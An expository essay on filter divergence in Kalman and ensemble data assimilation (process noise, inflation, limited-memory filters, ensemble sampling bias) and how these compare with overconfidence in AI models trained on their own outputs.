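# Overconfidence in self-training loops and the remedies of data assimilation

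## The Kalman filter and the self-training loop

Data assimilation estimates the current state of a changing system by combining a model's forecast with new observations. Its best-known use is weather forecasting. *Data Assimilation in the Geosciences* (Carrassi, Bocquet and colleagues, 2017) puts a typical problem at about a billion unknowns and ten million observations. The observations never cover the whole atmosphere, so a model has to fill the gaps, and the estimate depends a good deal on how much weight the forecast and the observations each get.

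Many data assimilation methods descend from the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. The filter keeps a running estimate of its own uncertainty. When that estimate is too small, the filter gives new observations almost no weight, and its estimate of the state can drift away from the truth. The end result is called filter divergence, where the real error is far larger than the reported one and observations no longer bring the estimate back. One remedy, inflation, widens the stated uncertainty. Another, localisation, cuts off an observation's effect on distant or unrelated parts of the state. A third is to include model-error terms, which add some uncertainty at every forecast step because the model of the system is imperfect.

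Machine learning has a problem that looks similar. Developers now train AI models on answers, labels or scores that the models themselves produced, and this can make a model more confident without making it more accurate. Which remedies from data assimilation have a counterpart that keeps a self-trained AI system calibrated and open to outside correction, and where does the comparison fail?

### The forecast and analysis cycle

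Suppose the unknown state is a single number, the temperature of a tank of water. The filter holds an estimate of the temperature and a variance, which is the average squared error the estimate should have. A variance of 1 means a typical error of about one degree, and a variance of 0.01 means about a tenth of a degree.

Each cycle has two steps. In the forecast step, a model of the tank carries the estimate ahead to the time of the next thermometer reading. If the model multiplies the temperature by some factor m, it multiplies any error by m too, and the variance by m². The filter then adds the model-error variance Q, an allowance for whatever the model gets wrong:

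P = m² × (previous variance) + Q

P is the forecast variance. In the analysis step the reading arrives. It has an observation-error variance R, which describes how noisy the thermometer is. The difference between the reading and the forecast is the innovation, and the filter moves its estimate by a fraction K of it, the gain:

K = P / (P + R)

new estimate = forecast + K × innovation

new variance = (1 − K) × P

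The new estimate and variance (the analysis) feed the next forecast step, and the cycle repeats. The gain K is close to 1 when P is much larger than R, so the estimate moves almost all the way to the reading, and close to 0 when P is much smaller than R, so the estimate hardly moves. Popov and Sandu (2020) prove in *An Explicit Probabilistic Derivation of Inflation in a Scalar Ensemble Kalman Filter* that the new variance in this one-number case equals R × K. Since K is always below 1, the filter's reported uncertainty after every update is lower than the thermometer's.

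Suppose the forecast is 20 degrees and the reading is 30, so the innovation is 10, and R is 1. If P is 1, the gain is 0.5, the estimate moves by 5 to 25, and the new variance is 0.5. If P is 0.01, the gain is 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099, the estimate moves by about 0.1 to 20.1, and the new variance is about 0.0099. The two cases differ only in the reported forecast variance, but the correction is about fifty times larger in the first.

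A Kalman filter can easily reach a forecast variance of 0.01. If P starts at 1, R is 1, and the filter assumes a constant temperature (m = 1) with no model error (Q = 0), the variance falls to 1/2 after one reading, 1/3 after two, and 1/100 after ninety-nine. This is correct if the tank's temperature really is constant. The filter is then averaging a hundred equally good numbers, the starting guess and ninety-nine readings, so one more reading should change the average very little. But if a heater makes the temperature jump from 20 to 30 and stay there, the filter needs another hundred readings to cover half the distance, while its reported variance falls to 1/200.

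### Reported variance and real error

The P in the gain formula is the variance that the filter reports. The real error cannot enter the formula because nobody knows the true temperature. As Carrassi and colleagues point out, the reported variances in a Kalman filter do not depend on the observed values. They follow from m, Q, R and the starting variance, so an engineer could compute all of them before the first reading. A string of large innovations therefore does not raise P, and a filter that misses by ten degrees each time reports the same confidence as one that misses by a tenth of a degree.

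A filter whose estimate is wrong but whose reported variance is small gives almost no weight to the evidence that would correct it. *Ensemble-Based Atmospheric Data Assimilation* (Hamill, 2004) describes this effect in weather forecasting, where too small a forecast variance keeps the analysis from moving far enough towards the observations. A small gain does harm only when the reported error has shrunk and the real error has not. Analysis steps never raise the reported variance, and forecast steps raise it only if the system amplifies errors, as chaotic weather does, or if Q is large enough to make up the loss.

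Welch and Bishop's *An Introduction to the Kalman Filter* (1995) shows how much the settings matter, using a filter that estimates a constant voltage from fifty noisy readings. The filter starts with a variance of 1, and by the fiftieth reading the reported variance has settled at about 0.0002. If the variance had started at zero, with Q also at zero, the gain would have stayed at zero and the filter would have kept its first guess regardless of the readings. Welch and Bishop also set R a hundred times too high, which made the estimate slow to respond, and then a hundred times too low, which made it follow the noise. R is easier to set correctly than Q, because an engineer can measure an instrument's noise beforehand, while Q describes errors in the model of a process that usually can't be observed directly.

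### The innovation check

An engineer can often catch an overconfident filter, without knowing the truth, by comparing its average squared innovation with P + R. Each innovation contains the forecast's error and the instrument's error. If these errors are independent, their variances add, so the two quantities should match. *The Ensemble Kalman filter*, a set of University of Reading training slides by Chen, gives this comparison as one of two ways to tune a filter's stated uncertainty.

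In the two updates above, the squared innovation was 100. Its average should be about 2 for the filter with P = 1 and about 1.01 for the filter with P = 0.01, so it was roughly 50 times too large for the first and 99 times too large for the second. A single reading like that might come from a broken thermometer, but a long run of them means that P, R or the model is wrong.

Forecasters cannot compute the full set of variances for a billion unknowns, so they run an ensemble of perhaps ten to a few hundred parallel forecasts and use its spread in place of P.

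In *Covariance-Informed Ensemble Score Filtering*, Liang, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2026) write the innovation check as a ratio. It is the sum of the squared innovations over all observations divided by the total expected from the ensemble spread and R, with a small correction for the number of ensemble members. In a well-calibrated system the ratio fluctuates around 1. A ratio that stays above 1 is consistent with too little ensemble spread, and one that stays below 1 is consistent with too much. Because the ratio is noisy from cycle to cycle, they smooth it, giving the newest value a weight of 30%.

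The check tests the sum P + R, so a high ratio can also come from an R that is too low, or from a steady bias in the model or the instrument. It is also poor at detecting an underestimated P when instrument noise dominates. Suppose R is 1 and the reported P is 0.01, but the real forecast variance is 0.05, five times the reported figure. The expected ratio rises only from 1 to 1.04, and an engineer would need thousands of readings to distinguish that rise from chance.

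### Self-training loops

In a self-training loop, a model produces answers, a developer trains it on them, and the trained model answers again. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) built a deliberately simple loop in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*. They had a small language model answer 3,000 quiz questions, trained it on its answers, and repeated this with the same questions for five rounds.

A self-training loop fine-tunes a model on its own text, meaning that it trains the existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Developers do this on purpose to improve a model or to save the cost of human labels. Sumit and colleagues observe that anyone who trains a model on recent web pages also does some of this by accident, since other models wrote part of the web. Over many rounds, a model's output can become less varied and then worse, which researchers call model collapse.

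Image classifiers often learn from pseudo-labels. A developer might have a thousand labelled photographs and a million unlabelled ones. The classifier trains on the thousand, guesses labels for the million, and then trains on these pseudo-labels as though people had supplied them. If it mistakes a fox for a dog, it then trains on that photograph as an example of a dog.

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever output earns a high score. The score normally comes from outside the model, such as from an answer key. Without one, a developer can have the model attempt the same maths problem sixteen times, treat the answers as votes, and reward the most common one. If eleven attempts make the same mistake and reach the same wrong answer, the developer rewards that answer.

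### Calibration, discrimination and entropy

A language model has no single P. It gives probabilities, and people who study its confidence look at several properties of them.

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. If it gives every answer a confidence of 60%, it is perfectly calibrated, because its stated confidence matches how often it is right. But a user can't tell from these confidences which answers to double-check. Now suppose the model gives each of the six right answers a confidence of 99% and each of the four wrong ones 90%. It is badly overconfident, with an average confidence of about 95% and an accuracy of 60%. Its discrimination is still perfect, because every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one. A user who discarded every answer below 95% would remove all four wrong answers and keep all six right ones.

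The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for the model that gives 60% to everything and 1 for the other model. A developer can often fix general overconfidence after training by rescaling all of a model's confidences with one number, called a temperature, but Sumit and colleagues note that rescaling cannot in general repair poor discrimination.

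Entropy measures how spread out a model's probabilities are over the possible outputs. It is −Σ p ln p, the sum of each probability times its natural logarithm, with the sign changed. For a question with four options, a model that gives 25% to each has an entropy of 1.39, while one that gives 97% to one option and 1% to each of the others has an entropy of 0.17. Low entropy means high confidence, whether or not the favoured option is correct. Entropy is the closest counterpart here to the filter's reported P, and like P it can be computed without knowing the truth.

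*Position* (2026) argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves. It says that a model can compute many consistency checks on its own, but needs some external source of ground truth to check its calibration, meaning whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy. The innovation check also needs an external source, which the thermometer provides.

Self-training may also start from a model that is already overconfident. Before any self-training, the model that Sumit and colleagues used had an average confidence of 0.963 and an accuracy of 0.573 on 600 multiple-choice questions. Ordinary training for chat seems to contribute to language models' overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions are significantly worse calibrated than their base models.

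### A loop without observations

The comparison between filters and self-trained models is imperfect, because a diverging filter still receives observations but gives them too little weight, while many self-training loops receive none.

If the tank's filter receives its own forecast in place of each thermometer reading, the innovation is zero and the estimate does not change. But the variance formula does not depend on where a reading came from, so P still falls from 1 to 1/2, then to 1/3, just as it did with the real thermometer. After ninety-nine of these readings, the filter's stated variance is 0.01, although it has no more information about the tank than it did at the start. The innovation check does not detect the error either, because innovations of zero give a ratio of zero, which an engineer would normally take as a sign that the stated uncertainty is too large.

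Neural networks do not update a variance by this formula, and their confidence need not rise in the same way. Sumit and colleagues show that training a model on exact samples of its own output does not systematically raise its confidence, so where confidence does rise, something about the particular loop must be causing it. The lack of outside information is a separate problem that limits what a remedy such as inflation could do. Inflation works by giving more weight to the next real observation, which has no effect in a loop that never receives one.

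## Spacecraft tracking with a wrong model of motion

In the 1960s, NASA and its contractors used Kalman filters for orbit determination, which means working out a spacecraft's position and velocity from radio tracking data. Their engineers were some of the first to struggle with filter divergence, even though they had plenty of good observations. Jazwinski and Bailie (1967) explain in *Adaptive Filtering* that small errors in the model of the spacecraft's motion hardly matter while the filter's uncertainty is large. Precise observations shrink the uncertainty quickly, so the problem appears sooner with better instruments. Once the uncertainty is smaller than the model's errors, the innovations begin to grow and the estimate drifts away from the spacecraft.

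The models contained errors in small forces such as drag, venting and gas leaks and in the masses of planets, and they were simplified so that the computers could keep up. In the 1967 report that forms *Suboptimal Filtering, Part 2* (Jazwinski, Schmidt and colleagues, 1968), Stanley Schmidt of the contractor Analytical Mechanics Associates explained why such errors do more damage than measurement errors. A tracking station's errors stay within bounds, and they matter less as more readings come in. An unmodelled force changes the spacecraft's acceleration, so the error in position grows roughly with the square of time. In straight-line motion, a steady unmodelled acceleration of one millionth of a metre per second squared shifts a spacecraft by about 6 metres in an hour and 3.7 kilometres in a day. Over a short stretch of data, a slightly wrong starting position and velocity can still fit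 the readings, but over a long stretch no starting position and velocity fits them all.

### Schmidt's example

Schmidt reduced the problem to one number. The true quantity starts at 10 and rises by 1 at every step, but the filter's model treats it as constant. The measurement variance R is 1, and the filter starts with an estimate of 10 and a variance of 1. The readings are exact, although the filter allows for noise.

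With no model-error variance, the filter takes a plain average, as it did with the water tank. After n steps its estimate is the average of 10, 11, and so on up to 10 + n, which is 10 + n/2, while the true value is 10 + n. After ten steps the estimate is 15 and the true value is 20. The reported variance is 1/11, which is a standard deviation of 0.30, so the actual error of 5 is nearly seventeen times that. After a hundred steps the error is 50 and the reported standard deviation is 0.10.

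The discrepancy shows up in the innovation at every step. The innovation at step n is (n + 1)/2, so it is 1 at the first step, 1.5 at the second and 5.5 at the tenth. But the gain is 1/(n + 1), which shrinks as fast as the innovation grows. Their product, the correction to the estimate, is always one half. The estimate therefore rises by 0.5 per step while the truth rises by 1, for as long as the filter runs.

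Hagar (1973), in *Model Error Compensation Techniques for Linear Filtering*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Texas, gives the general formula. If the starting variance is P0 and the model has a constant state with no model error, the gain at the m-th observation is

K = P0 / (m × P0 + R)

Each reading adds 1/R to the inverse of the variance, so after m readings the inverse variance is 1/P0 + m/R. The gain is the variance divided by R, which equals P0/(R + m × P0) and tends to zero as m grows. Once m × P0 is much larger than R, the gain is close to 1/m whatever P0 was. An engineer who responds to divergence by starting the filter with a larger variance will therefore change the first few updates and very little after that.

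### Adding model-error variance

The simplest remedy is a fixed Q above zero, which engineers call process noise. The variance then stops falling when each reading removes as much as each forecast adds. For a constant model that happens when the forecast variance P satisfies

P² = Q × (P + R)

With R = 1 and Q = 1, P settles at 1.62 and the gain at 0.62. The truth on Schmidt's ramp moves by 1 per step, and each update moves the estimate by the gain times the innovation, so the estimate keeps pace once that product equals 1. The innovation is then 1/0.62, or 1.62, and the estimate lags the truth by a constant 0.62 after each update. With Q = 0.1, the gain settles at 0.27, the innovation at 3.7 and the lag at 2.7.

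Both Q = 1 and Q = 0.1 stop the error from growing, but only with Q = 1 is the filter's reported standard deviation larger than the remaining lag. After an update with Q = 1, the reported standard deviation is 0.79 and the lag is 0.62. With Q = 0.1, the reported standard deviation is 0.52, about a fifth of the lag. On this ramp, Q has to be about 0.76 before the lag falls within one reported standard deviation.

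(Anyone who looks up Schmidt's equations should know that they use the letter Q for measurement noise, the quantity called R above, and a different symbol for the added model noise.)

Schmidt saw a difficulty with this method. The filter is optimal if the real errors behave like the random pushes that Q describes, but the engineer usually doesn't know what the errors are like, and a badly chosen Q adds another error to the model. Q is the wrong description of the ramp's error, which always pushes in the same direction, as the systematic errors of weather models do. Q works there only because it keeps the gain up. Choosing Q has remained difficult. Stacey and D'Amico (2019), in *Adaptive and Dynamically Constrained Process Noise Estimation for Orbit Determination*, describe the common techniques as needing offline tuning and advance knowledge of the forces on the spacecraft.

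### Discounting old readings

Before Kalman filters became common, analysts fitted orbits to whole batches of data by least squares. They could keep the fit reasonable by discarding old batches by hand. Schmidt suspected that this was why the engineering literature contained so little about how model errors affected these methods. The remaining remedies automate the idea of discarding old data.

Schmidt's own proposal gives the newest reading more weight than the ordinary formula does. In one dimension the gain becomes

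K = (P + c × R) / (P + R)

where the engineer sets c between 0 and 1. At c = 0 this is the ordinary filter. At c = 1 the gain is 1 and the estimate jumps to each new reading. The reported variance needs a matching change, and it settles at c × R. With c = 0.5 on the ramp, the gain settles at two thirds and the lag at 0.5.

Some trust in the instrument justifies the compensation. If an engineer knows that a range measurement can't be wrong by more than some amount, and the filter's predicted range differs from the measured one by more than that, Schmidt argued that the filter must have put too much emphasis on past data. Without some trust in the measurements, Schmidt saw no way to devise any compensation, since there would be no reason to prefer them over the model.

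Age-weighting, which Hagar credits to S. L. Fagin, gives older readings less weight. At each cycle the engineer multiplies the variance by a factor s slightly above 1, which ensemble forecasters call multiplicative inflation. The weight of a reading then shrinks by a factor of s with each step of age. For a constant model the gain settles at (s − 1)/s, so s = 2.62 gives the same settled gain as Q = 1. At this value of s, a reading one step old has 38% of the weight of the newest, and one two steps old has 15%.

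A limited-memory filter drops old readings altogether. It does not have to store them all, because inverse variances add up and can therefore also be subtracted. After ten steps of the ramp, the ordinary filter has an estimate of 15 and an inverse variance of 11. After the first six values it had an estimate of 12.5 and an inverse variance of 6. Subtracting gives

(11 × 15 − 6 × 12.5) / (11 − 6) = 18

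which is the average of the last five readings, 16 to 20. The lag is 2, and the reported variance is 1/5.

Jazwinski, Schmidt and colleagues (1968), in *Suboptimal Filtering, Part 3*, compared an ordinary Kalman filter with a limited-memory filter on a simulated spacecraft moving straight out from the Earth and falling back. They generated the readings with a gravitational constant about 0.08% higher than the one in the filters. The ordinary filter's calculated uncertainty soon became very small, but its estimates diverged from the true orbit, and the ratio of its actual error to its calculated error grew almost exponentially. The limited-memory filter discarded data in batches of ten, so it always used the last ten to twenty readings. Its actual error stayed below three times the calculated error, except for one spike in the velocity error after a twenty-hour gap in the data. The ratio rose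 gradually within each batch and dropped when the filter discarded the old readings, so the model was evidently not accurate enough even for the two hours that twenty readings covered.

### The price when the model is right

A filter that keeps discounting past readings can't make full use of them when they are informative. Schmidt's report sketches how, with a correct model, the ordinary filter's error tends to zero as readings accumulate, while any compensated filter's error levels off at a value that depends on the settings. The table gives the figures for the one-number example. The second and third columns are for the ramp, and the last is for a quantity that really is constant, with readings whose actual noise variance is 1.

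| Filter | Lag behind the ramp | Reported standard deviation | Real standard error if the quantity is constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy, after ten steps | 5 | 0.30 | 0.30, and still falling |
| Q = 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Last five readings only | 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Q = 1 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Overweighting with c = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

When the quantity is constant and Q = 1, the filter is never more accurate than an average of about two readings, even after thousands of readings. With Q = 0.1, the limit is the accuracy of an average of about six. An engineer who sets Q is choosing between these two kinds of error, and has to guess how wrong the model is to choose well.

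### Hagar's rendezvous

Hagar tested the remedies on two spacecraft meeting in Earth orbit. A radar on the approaching vehicle measures its closing speed on the target. In the filter's model, this speed is constant, which is correct to a first approximation only if the approach runs exactly along the target's local horizontal. If the approach is about 5 degrees off the horizontal, the difference in gravity between the two vehicles changes the closing speed at a rate proportional to the distance between them.

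The vehicles start 10 kilometres apart, closing at 1 metre per second. The radar measures the closing speed every ten seconds with a typical error of 0.1 metres per second. At first the true speed changes by about 0.003 metres per second between readings, too little to notice in any one of them. By Hagar's equations, the true closing speed after a thousand seconds, or a hundred readings, is 0.69 metres per second. An uncompensated filter, which averages the whole history, would estimate about 0.84 with a reported standard deviation of 0.01, so its error would be about fifteen times the reported standard deviation.

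Hagar then ran compensated filters for 384 readings, using Schmidt's overweighting at several strengths, and calculated values of Q that should perform equivalently. At the weakest setting, 64% of the estimates fell within one reported standard deviation of the truth, close to the 68% expected of a calibrated filter. However, most of the errors had the same sign, so the model error was already biasing the estimates. A somewhat stronger setting removed the visible bias for the length of the run. At the strongest setting, the estimates followed the radar readings and were no more accurate than the readings themselves.

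Hagar did not expect the intermediate settings to work indefinitely. In the linearised equations, the closing speed changes at an ever-increasing rate, without limit, so a constant Q only delays divergence. Schmidt's ramp avoids this because it adds the same error at every step, so a filter with a fixed gain lags by a constant amount. Suppose instead that the quantity rises by 1, then 2, then 3, and so on. A filter with Q = 1 lags by about 5.8 after ten steps and about 61 after a hundred. The ordinary filter's errors would be much larger, at 35 and 3,350, but the lag with Q = 1 still keeps growing while the reported standard deviation stays at 0.79.

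How much this matters depends on how long the filter has to run. A rendezvous lasts a limited time, and Hagar's equations hold only while the vehicles are close together, so a sufficiently long delay may be enough for the mission. A filter that has to run indefinitely needs a way to raise Q as the model gets worse.

### Setting Q from the innovations

Jazwinski and Bailie let large innovations raise P, which never happens in an ordinary Kalman filter. They looked for the Q that would make the next innovations most probable. For a single innovation and a constant model, the answer is short:

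Q = innovation² − (previous variance + R)

or zero if that is negative. The bracket is the squared innovation that the filter would expect if its model were perfect. If the actual one is no larger, the filter adds nothing and behaves as usual. If it is larger, the filter puts the excess down to model error and adds it to P before using the reading.

On Schmidt's ramp, the first innovation is 1. Its square is below the expected value of 2, so Q is zero. The second innovation is 1.5. Its square, 2.25, exceeds the expected 1.5 by 0.75, so Q becomes 0.75. Q is then about 1.22 and 0.92 before settling at 1. The gain settles at 0.62, the same as in the filter with a fixed Q of 1, but here nobody had to choose Q beforehand.

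The rule does even better on the accelerating quantity. Whenever Q is above zero, the lag after an update equals R divided by the innovation. Larger innovations move the gain closer to 1, so the estimate follows the readings more closely. After ten steps the lag is about 0.1, compared with 5.8 for the fixed Q.

One innovation is a poor statistical sample, and real readings are noisy. Even with a perfect model, a squared innovation exceeds its expected value about one time in three, and each time the rule adds variance that the filter did not need. Jazwinski and Bailie accepted this because the readings after an outlier bring P back down, and the engineer can cap Q. They were more worried about methods that average over the whole history, because the estimate of Q then settles to a constant and the innovations can start to grow again. They wanted a sequence of innovations long enough to be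 statistically meaningful and short enough for the model to be roughly right throughout, but they doubted that any orbit determination problem allowed such a sequence.

Hagar's runs partly support them. When the filter set Q from the latest innovation alone, 65% of the estimates were within one reported standard deviation of the truth. This fell to 56% when it averaged the squares of the last ten innovations, and to 60% with the last twenty. These are single simulated runs with the same random noise, so the difference between 56% and 60% probably means little, but the errors were biased to one side in both averaged runs.

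### What compensation hides

Schmidt warned that compensating for model errors is meant for steering a spacecraft in real time. After the flight, analysts want to know what was wrong with the model, and their evidence is the innovations it can't explain. Compensation keeps those innovations small, so it can destroy the information the analysts need. Schmidt's example of post-flight analysis was a study of Mariner II tracking data that gave improved values for the masses of the Moon and Venus. A filter that attributed every discrepancy to random noise would have been poorly suited to that study.

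In the ramp example, the adaptive rule can hide evidence that the model is wrong. Without compensation, the innovations grow by 0.5 per step, which is easy to notice. Once the adaptive rule has settled, each squared innovation equals P + R, at 2.62, so the innovation check from the previous section gives a ratio of exactly 1, as it would for a healthy filter. The innovations are still all positive, so an engineer could find the drift by averaging them with their signs, but not by looking only at their squares.

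A filter can also estimate the model's error instead of covering for it. In Hagar's rendezvous, this meant adding the rate of change of the closing speed to the state as a second unknown. Hagar concluded that this was the best approach because it was the only one of the methods that improved the model. The filter still needed Q. With Q at zero, its reported uncertainty about the rate of change fell to almost nothing, its estimate stopped following the true rate, and the bias returned after about 800 seconds. Only 27% of the estimates fell within one reported standard deviation of the true value. A very small Q on the rate of change raised that to 75%, with a reported standard deviation of about 0.02 metres per second, a fifth of the radar's error.

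Hagar found much the same in a larger simulation of a spacecraft with an electric engine on a 152-day flight to the asteroid Eros. The engine's thrust differed from the plan, and the filter had to estimate the difference. With one of the simpler models of these thrust errors and a fixed Q, the position error was about 450 kilometres. When the filter also estimated Q from its innovations, the error fell to about 120 kilometres, but the filter needed up to 50% more computing time.

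## Ensemble filters with too few members

The spacecraft filters tracked only a few quantities, so they could store a full covariance matrix, a table with the variance of each unknown's error along its diagonal. The other entries are covariances, which describe how the errors in two unknowns vary together. For example, if a forecast is too warm in Bristol, it is probably too warm in Bath. For a weather model with a billion unknowns, the table would have 10¹⁸ entries, half of them duplicates, and would take up about four exabytes. Carrying it through one forecast step would take roughly one model run per unknown.

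The ensemble Kalman filter, which Geir Evensen introduced in 1994, estimates these variances and covariances from a set of parallel forecasts. A hundred forecasts of a billion numbers each fit in less than a terabyte. But a sample this small makes the filter overconfident even when its model of the atmosphere is perfect.

### Updating the members

Suppose P and R are both 1, as in the first water-tank update, so the gain and the correct analysis variance are both 0.5. If the filter moves every member halfway to the same reading, the distances between members halve and the variance falls to 0.25. In general, this procedure gives a variance of (1 − K)² × P, which omits the K² × R term for noise in the reading.

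In 1998 Houtekamer and Mitchell, and separately Burgers and colleagues, proposed giving each member its own copy of the reading with random noise added, which restores the missing term on average. Evensen's early ocean filters had not diverged even without this noise. Whitaker and Hamill (2002), in *Ensemble Data Assimilation without Perturbed Observations*, think they stayed stable because the instruments' errors were small compared with the other errors in those filters.

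The added noise is a small sample, so it introduces sampling error. Whitaker and Hamill's alternative moves the ensemble mean by the full gain but shrinks the members' deviations from the mean by a smaller fraction, about 29% in this example, so that the variance is exactly 0.5. In a test with one unknown, a filter that added noise to the readings needed 13 members to estimate the analysis variance as accurately as a filter without added noise did with five.

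### The bias from sampling

Neither version removes a second error. The analysis variance is

P × R / (P + R)

which is a concave function of P: it rises more and more slowly as P grows. If a sample overestimates P, the analysis variance rises by less than it would fall if the sample underestimated P by the same amount.

With P = 1 and R = 1 again, the correct analysis variance is 0.5. If half of all samples give a P of 0.5 and the other half give 1.5, the sampled P is right on average, but the analysis variances are 0.333 and 0.6, which average 0.467. Whitaker and Hamill ran the realistic version of this a million times with five randomly drawn members. The average sampled P was 1, the correct value, but the average analysis variance was about 0.44.

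The real error also increases, because a wrong P gives a wrong gain. When the true P and R are both 1, a filter with gain K has a real squared error of (1 − K)² + K². The two samples above give gains of 0.333 and 0.6, and real squared errors of 0.556 and 0.52. The filter's computed variance averages 0.467, while its real squared error averages 0.538.

For one unknown, this bias removes a fraction of roughly 2K(1 − K)/(N − 1) of the variance in the update, where K is the gain and N is the number of members. With a gain of 0.5, the loss is 12.5% for five members and 0.5% for a hundred. The loss is larger when a small ensemble assimilates many observations at once.

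### Inbreeding and the two-ensemble remedy

Houtekamer and Mitchell called the problem "inbreeding". The filter computes the gain from the same members that it then updates, so when they have too little spread, it computes the gain as if that spread were correct. The update also mixes the members with each other, so they are no longer independent samples. In *Adaptive covariance inflation in the ensemble Kalman filter by Gaussian scale mixtures*, Raanes, Bocquet and Carrassi (2019) count this loss of independence as inbreeding too, but say that its effect on later cycles is unclear.

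Houtekamer and Mitchell's remedy was to run two ensembles and update each with the gain computed from the other. In the example, suppose the sampled variances of ensembles A and B are each 0.5 or 1.5, independently of each other. A's new variance is (1 − K)² times its sampled variance, plus K² × R, where K is the gain computed from B. A's new variance averages 0.538 over the four combinations, which equals the real error.

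Van Leeuwen objected in 1999 that the two-ensemble method reverses the sign of the bias, and the two sides exchanged published comments. Whitaker and Hamill's test supports both sides. The filter's estimated variance was above 0.5, the value that an infinite ensemble would give. But a small ensemble does not achieve an error of 0.5, and the estimate matched the filter's actual error very accurately. The drawback is that each gain comes from only half of the members. With noisy readings, two N-member ensembles estimated the analysis variance with about the same typical error as one N-member ensemble.

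### Whether the spread goes to zero

A loss of a few percent per update would be serious if it compounded, and the usual account of filter divergence assumes that it does. The University of Reading's training slides describe a spiral in which the sample underestimates the forecast spread, so the filter gives the observations too little weight and computes too small an analysis spread. The next forecast starts from that smaller spread, and sampling reduces it again, until there is no spread left and the observations have no effect. The 2024 textbook *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* also describes repeated underestimation that ends with the filter unresponsive to observations.

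Raanes and colleagues call it a misconception that this bias makes the spread collapse to zero. The gain shrinks along with the spread, so each observation removes less variance.

In one of their examples, the model multiplies errors by √2 at each step, so the variance doubles, and R is 2. The exact filter's variance stays at 2 before each reading and 1 after it. If sampling removes an extra 10% of the variance at every update, the variance after each reading settles at 0.8. If the losses simply compounded, only 12% of the variance would be left after twenty cycles. The gain settles at 0.44 instead of 0.5, and the real squared error at 1.03 instead of 1, so the filter is overconfident but loses very little accuracy. A constant 10% is also larger than the real bias, which becomes a smaller fraction as the gain falls.

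Raanes and colleagues used 40 members to simulate a nonlinear problem with the same exact solution. The nonlinearity created new sampling error at every step. Even so, the long-run average variances were 1.95 and 0.98, close to the correct 2 and 1.

This argument depends on a forecast step that restores variance, either because errors grow or because a model-error term adds it. Generative models trained repeatedly on their own samples may have no equivalent step. If the state is constant and there is no model error, the ensemble's spread goes to zero, but so does the variance of the exact filter.

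Raanes and colleagues say that in a linear system, an ensemble filter with enough members diverges only if there is an error from outside the ensemble method, such as the wrong model of motion in Schmidt's ramp. They accept that a vicious circle can occur in a nonlinear, chaotic system. Their heuristic explanation is that an ensemble with too little spread may also spread out too slowly between observations, and that this shortfall in growth tends to be worse when the initial shortfall is larger. Proofs are scarce here, and *Accuracy of the Ensemble Kalman Filter in the Near-Linear Setting* (2024) presents the first analysis of a finite ensemble's error when the dynamics are nonlinear.

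In their 2011 workshop paper, *Evaluating methods for representing model error using ensemble data assimilation*, Whitaker and Hamill describe a version of the spiral that already includes some of these conditions. The spiral starts with sources of error that the ensemble misses, including errors in the model, and occurs in a chaotic system, where forecasts drift further from the truth if observations get too little weight. Raanes and colleagues would expect divergence there too. The two accounts differ only on the end state, since Whitaker and Hamill say that the variance can become "vanishingly small".

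A filter can diverge even when its spread is above zero. A gain of about 1%, like that of the water-tank filter with P = 0.01, is too small to bring the estimate back if errors grow by more than 1% between readings. The argument of Raanes and colleagues rules out only the simplest version of the spiral in the Reading slides, which requires only sampling error.

### Too few members for the unstable directions

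A small ensemble can also fail because it has no spread in some directions. Suppose two members forecast the temperatures in London and Paris. One has 10 degrees in London and 12 in Paris, and the other has 12 and 14. Both have Paris 2 degrees warmer, so the ensemble variance of the difference is zero. The real temperatures are 11 and 16, and a thermometer in each city reads exactly that.

The ensemble means are 11 and 13, so London's forecast is right and Paris's is 3 degrees too low. With R = 1 for each thermometer, the filter raises both cities by 1.2 degrees. This makes London's estimate worse, even though its thermometer agreed with the forecast. If the temperatures stay the same, further readings bring the estimates towards 12.5 and 14.5, which have the right average, but the difference between them stays at 2 degrees. Inflation does not help, because the ensemble variance of that difference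 is zero, and multiplying it leaves it at zero.

In general, N members can vary in at most N − 1 independent directions, and the filter can correct the forecast only in those. This condition is called rank deficiency. A hundred-member weather ensemble covers 99 directions out of perhaps a billion.

Ensemble filters can still work because errors in most directions shrink by themselves as the forecast runs. The filter mainly has to correct errors in the unstable directions, where they persist or grow. Raanes and colleagues conclude that a filter will almost surely diverge if its members do not outnumber these directions, and that inflation is then futile. In tests on the Lorenz model, a standard toy atmosphere with 40 variables arranged in a ring, nonlinear motion did not turn the ensemble enough to cover all of these directions. The model has 14 of them, and 14 members were not enough.

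According to the Reading slides, the number of unstable directions is generally unknown, and model errors raise the number of members needed. The practical advice is to run as many members as the computer allows. Weather centres can rarely run more than about a hundred, so they depend on localisation, which lets different regions use different combinations of members. Raanes and colleagues recommend localisation as the first remedy, ahead of inflation.

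### The finite-size filter

An ordinary ensemble filter treats the mean and covariance of its sample as exact. Bocquet (2011), in *Ensemble Kalman filtering without the intrinsic need for inflation*, derived a filter that treats them as uncertain, known as the finite-size filter or EnKF-N. It averages over all the means and covariances that could have produced the members, weighting each by its probability. The weights depend on a hyperprior, which is an assumption about which values were plausible before the ensemble ran, and Bocquet chose one that assumes as little as possible.

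For a single unknown, the result is a t distribution. If d is the distance of the truth from the ensemble mean, in sample standard deviations, its probability density is proportional to

(1 + d² / ((N − 1)(1 + 1/N)))^(−N/2)

This distribution has much fatter tails than the ordinary filter's bell curve. With five members, the probability that the truth lies more than three standard deviations from the mean is about 5%, compared with 0.27% for the bell curve. With many members, the two distributions are nearly the same.

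The fat tails make the gain depend on the observation. Suppose five members have a sample variance of 1, and R is 1. The ordinary filter moves halfway to any reading, so innovations of 1, 3 and 6 move it by 0.5, 1.5 and 3. Under the t distribution, the most probable value moves by about 0.5, 1.9 and 5.2. The gain rises because a reading far from the forecast is evidence that the sample underestimated the spread. Jazwinski and Bailie's rule for spacecraft also raised the gain after a large innovation, but here the size of the increase follows from the number of members.

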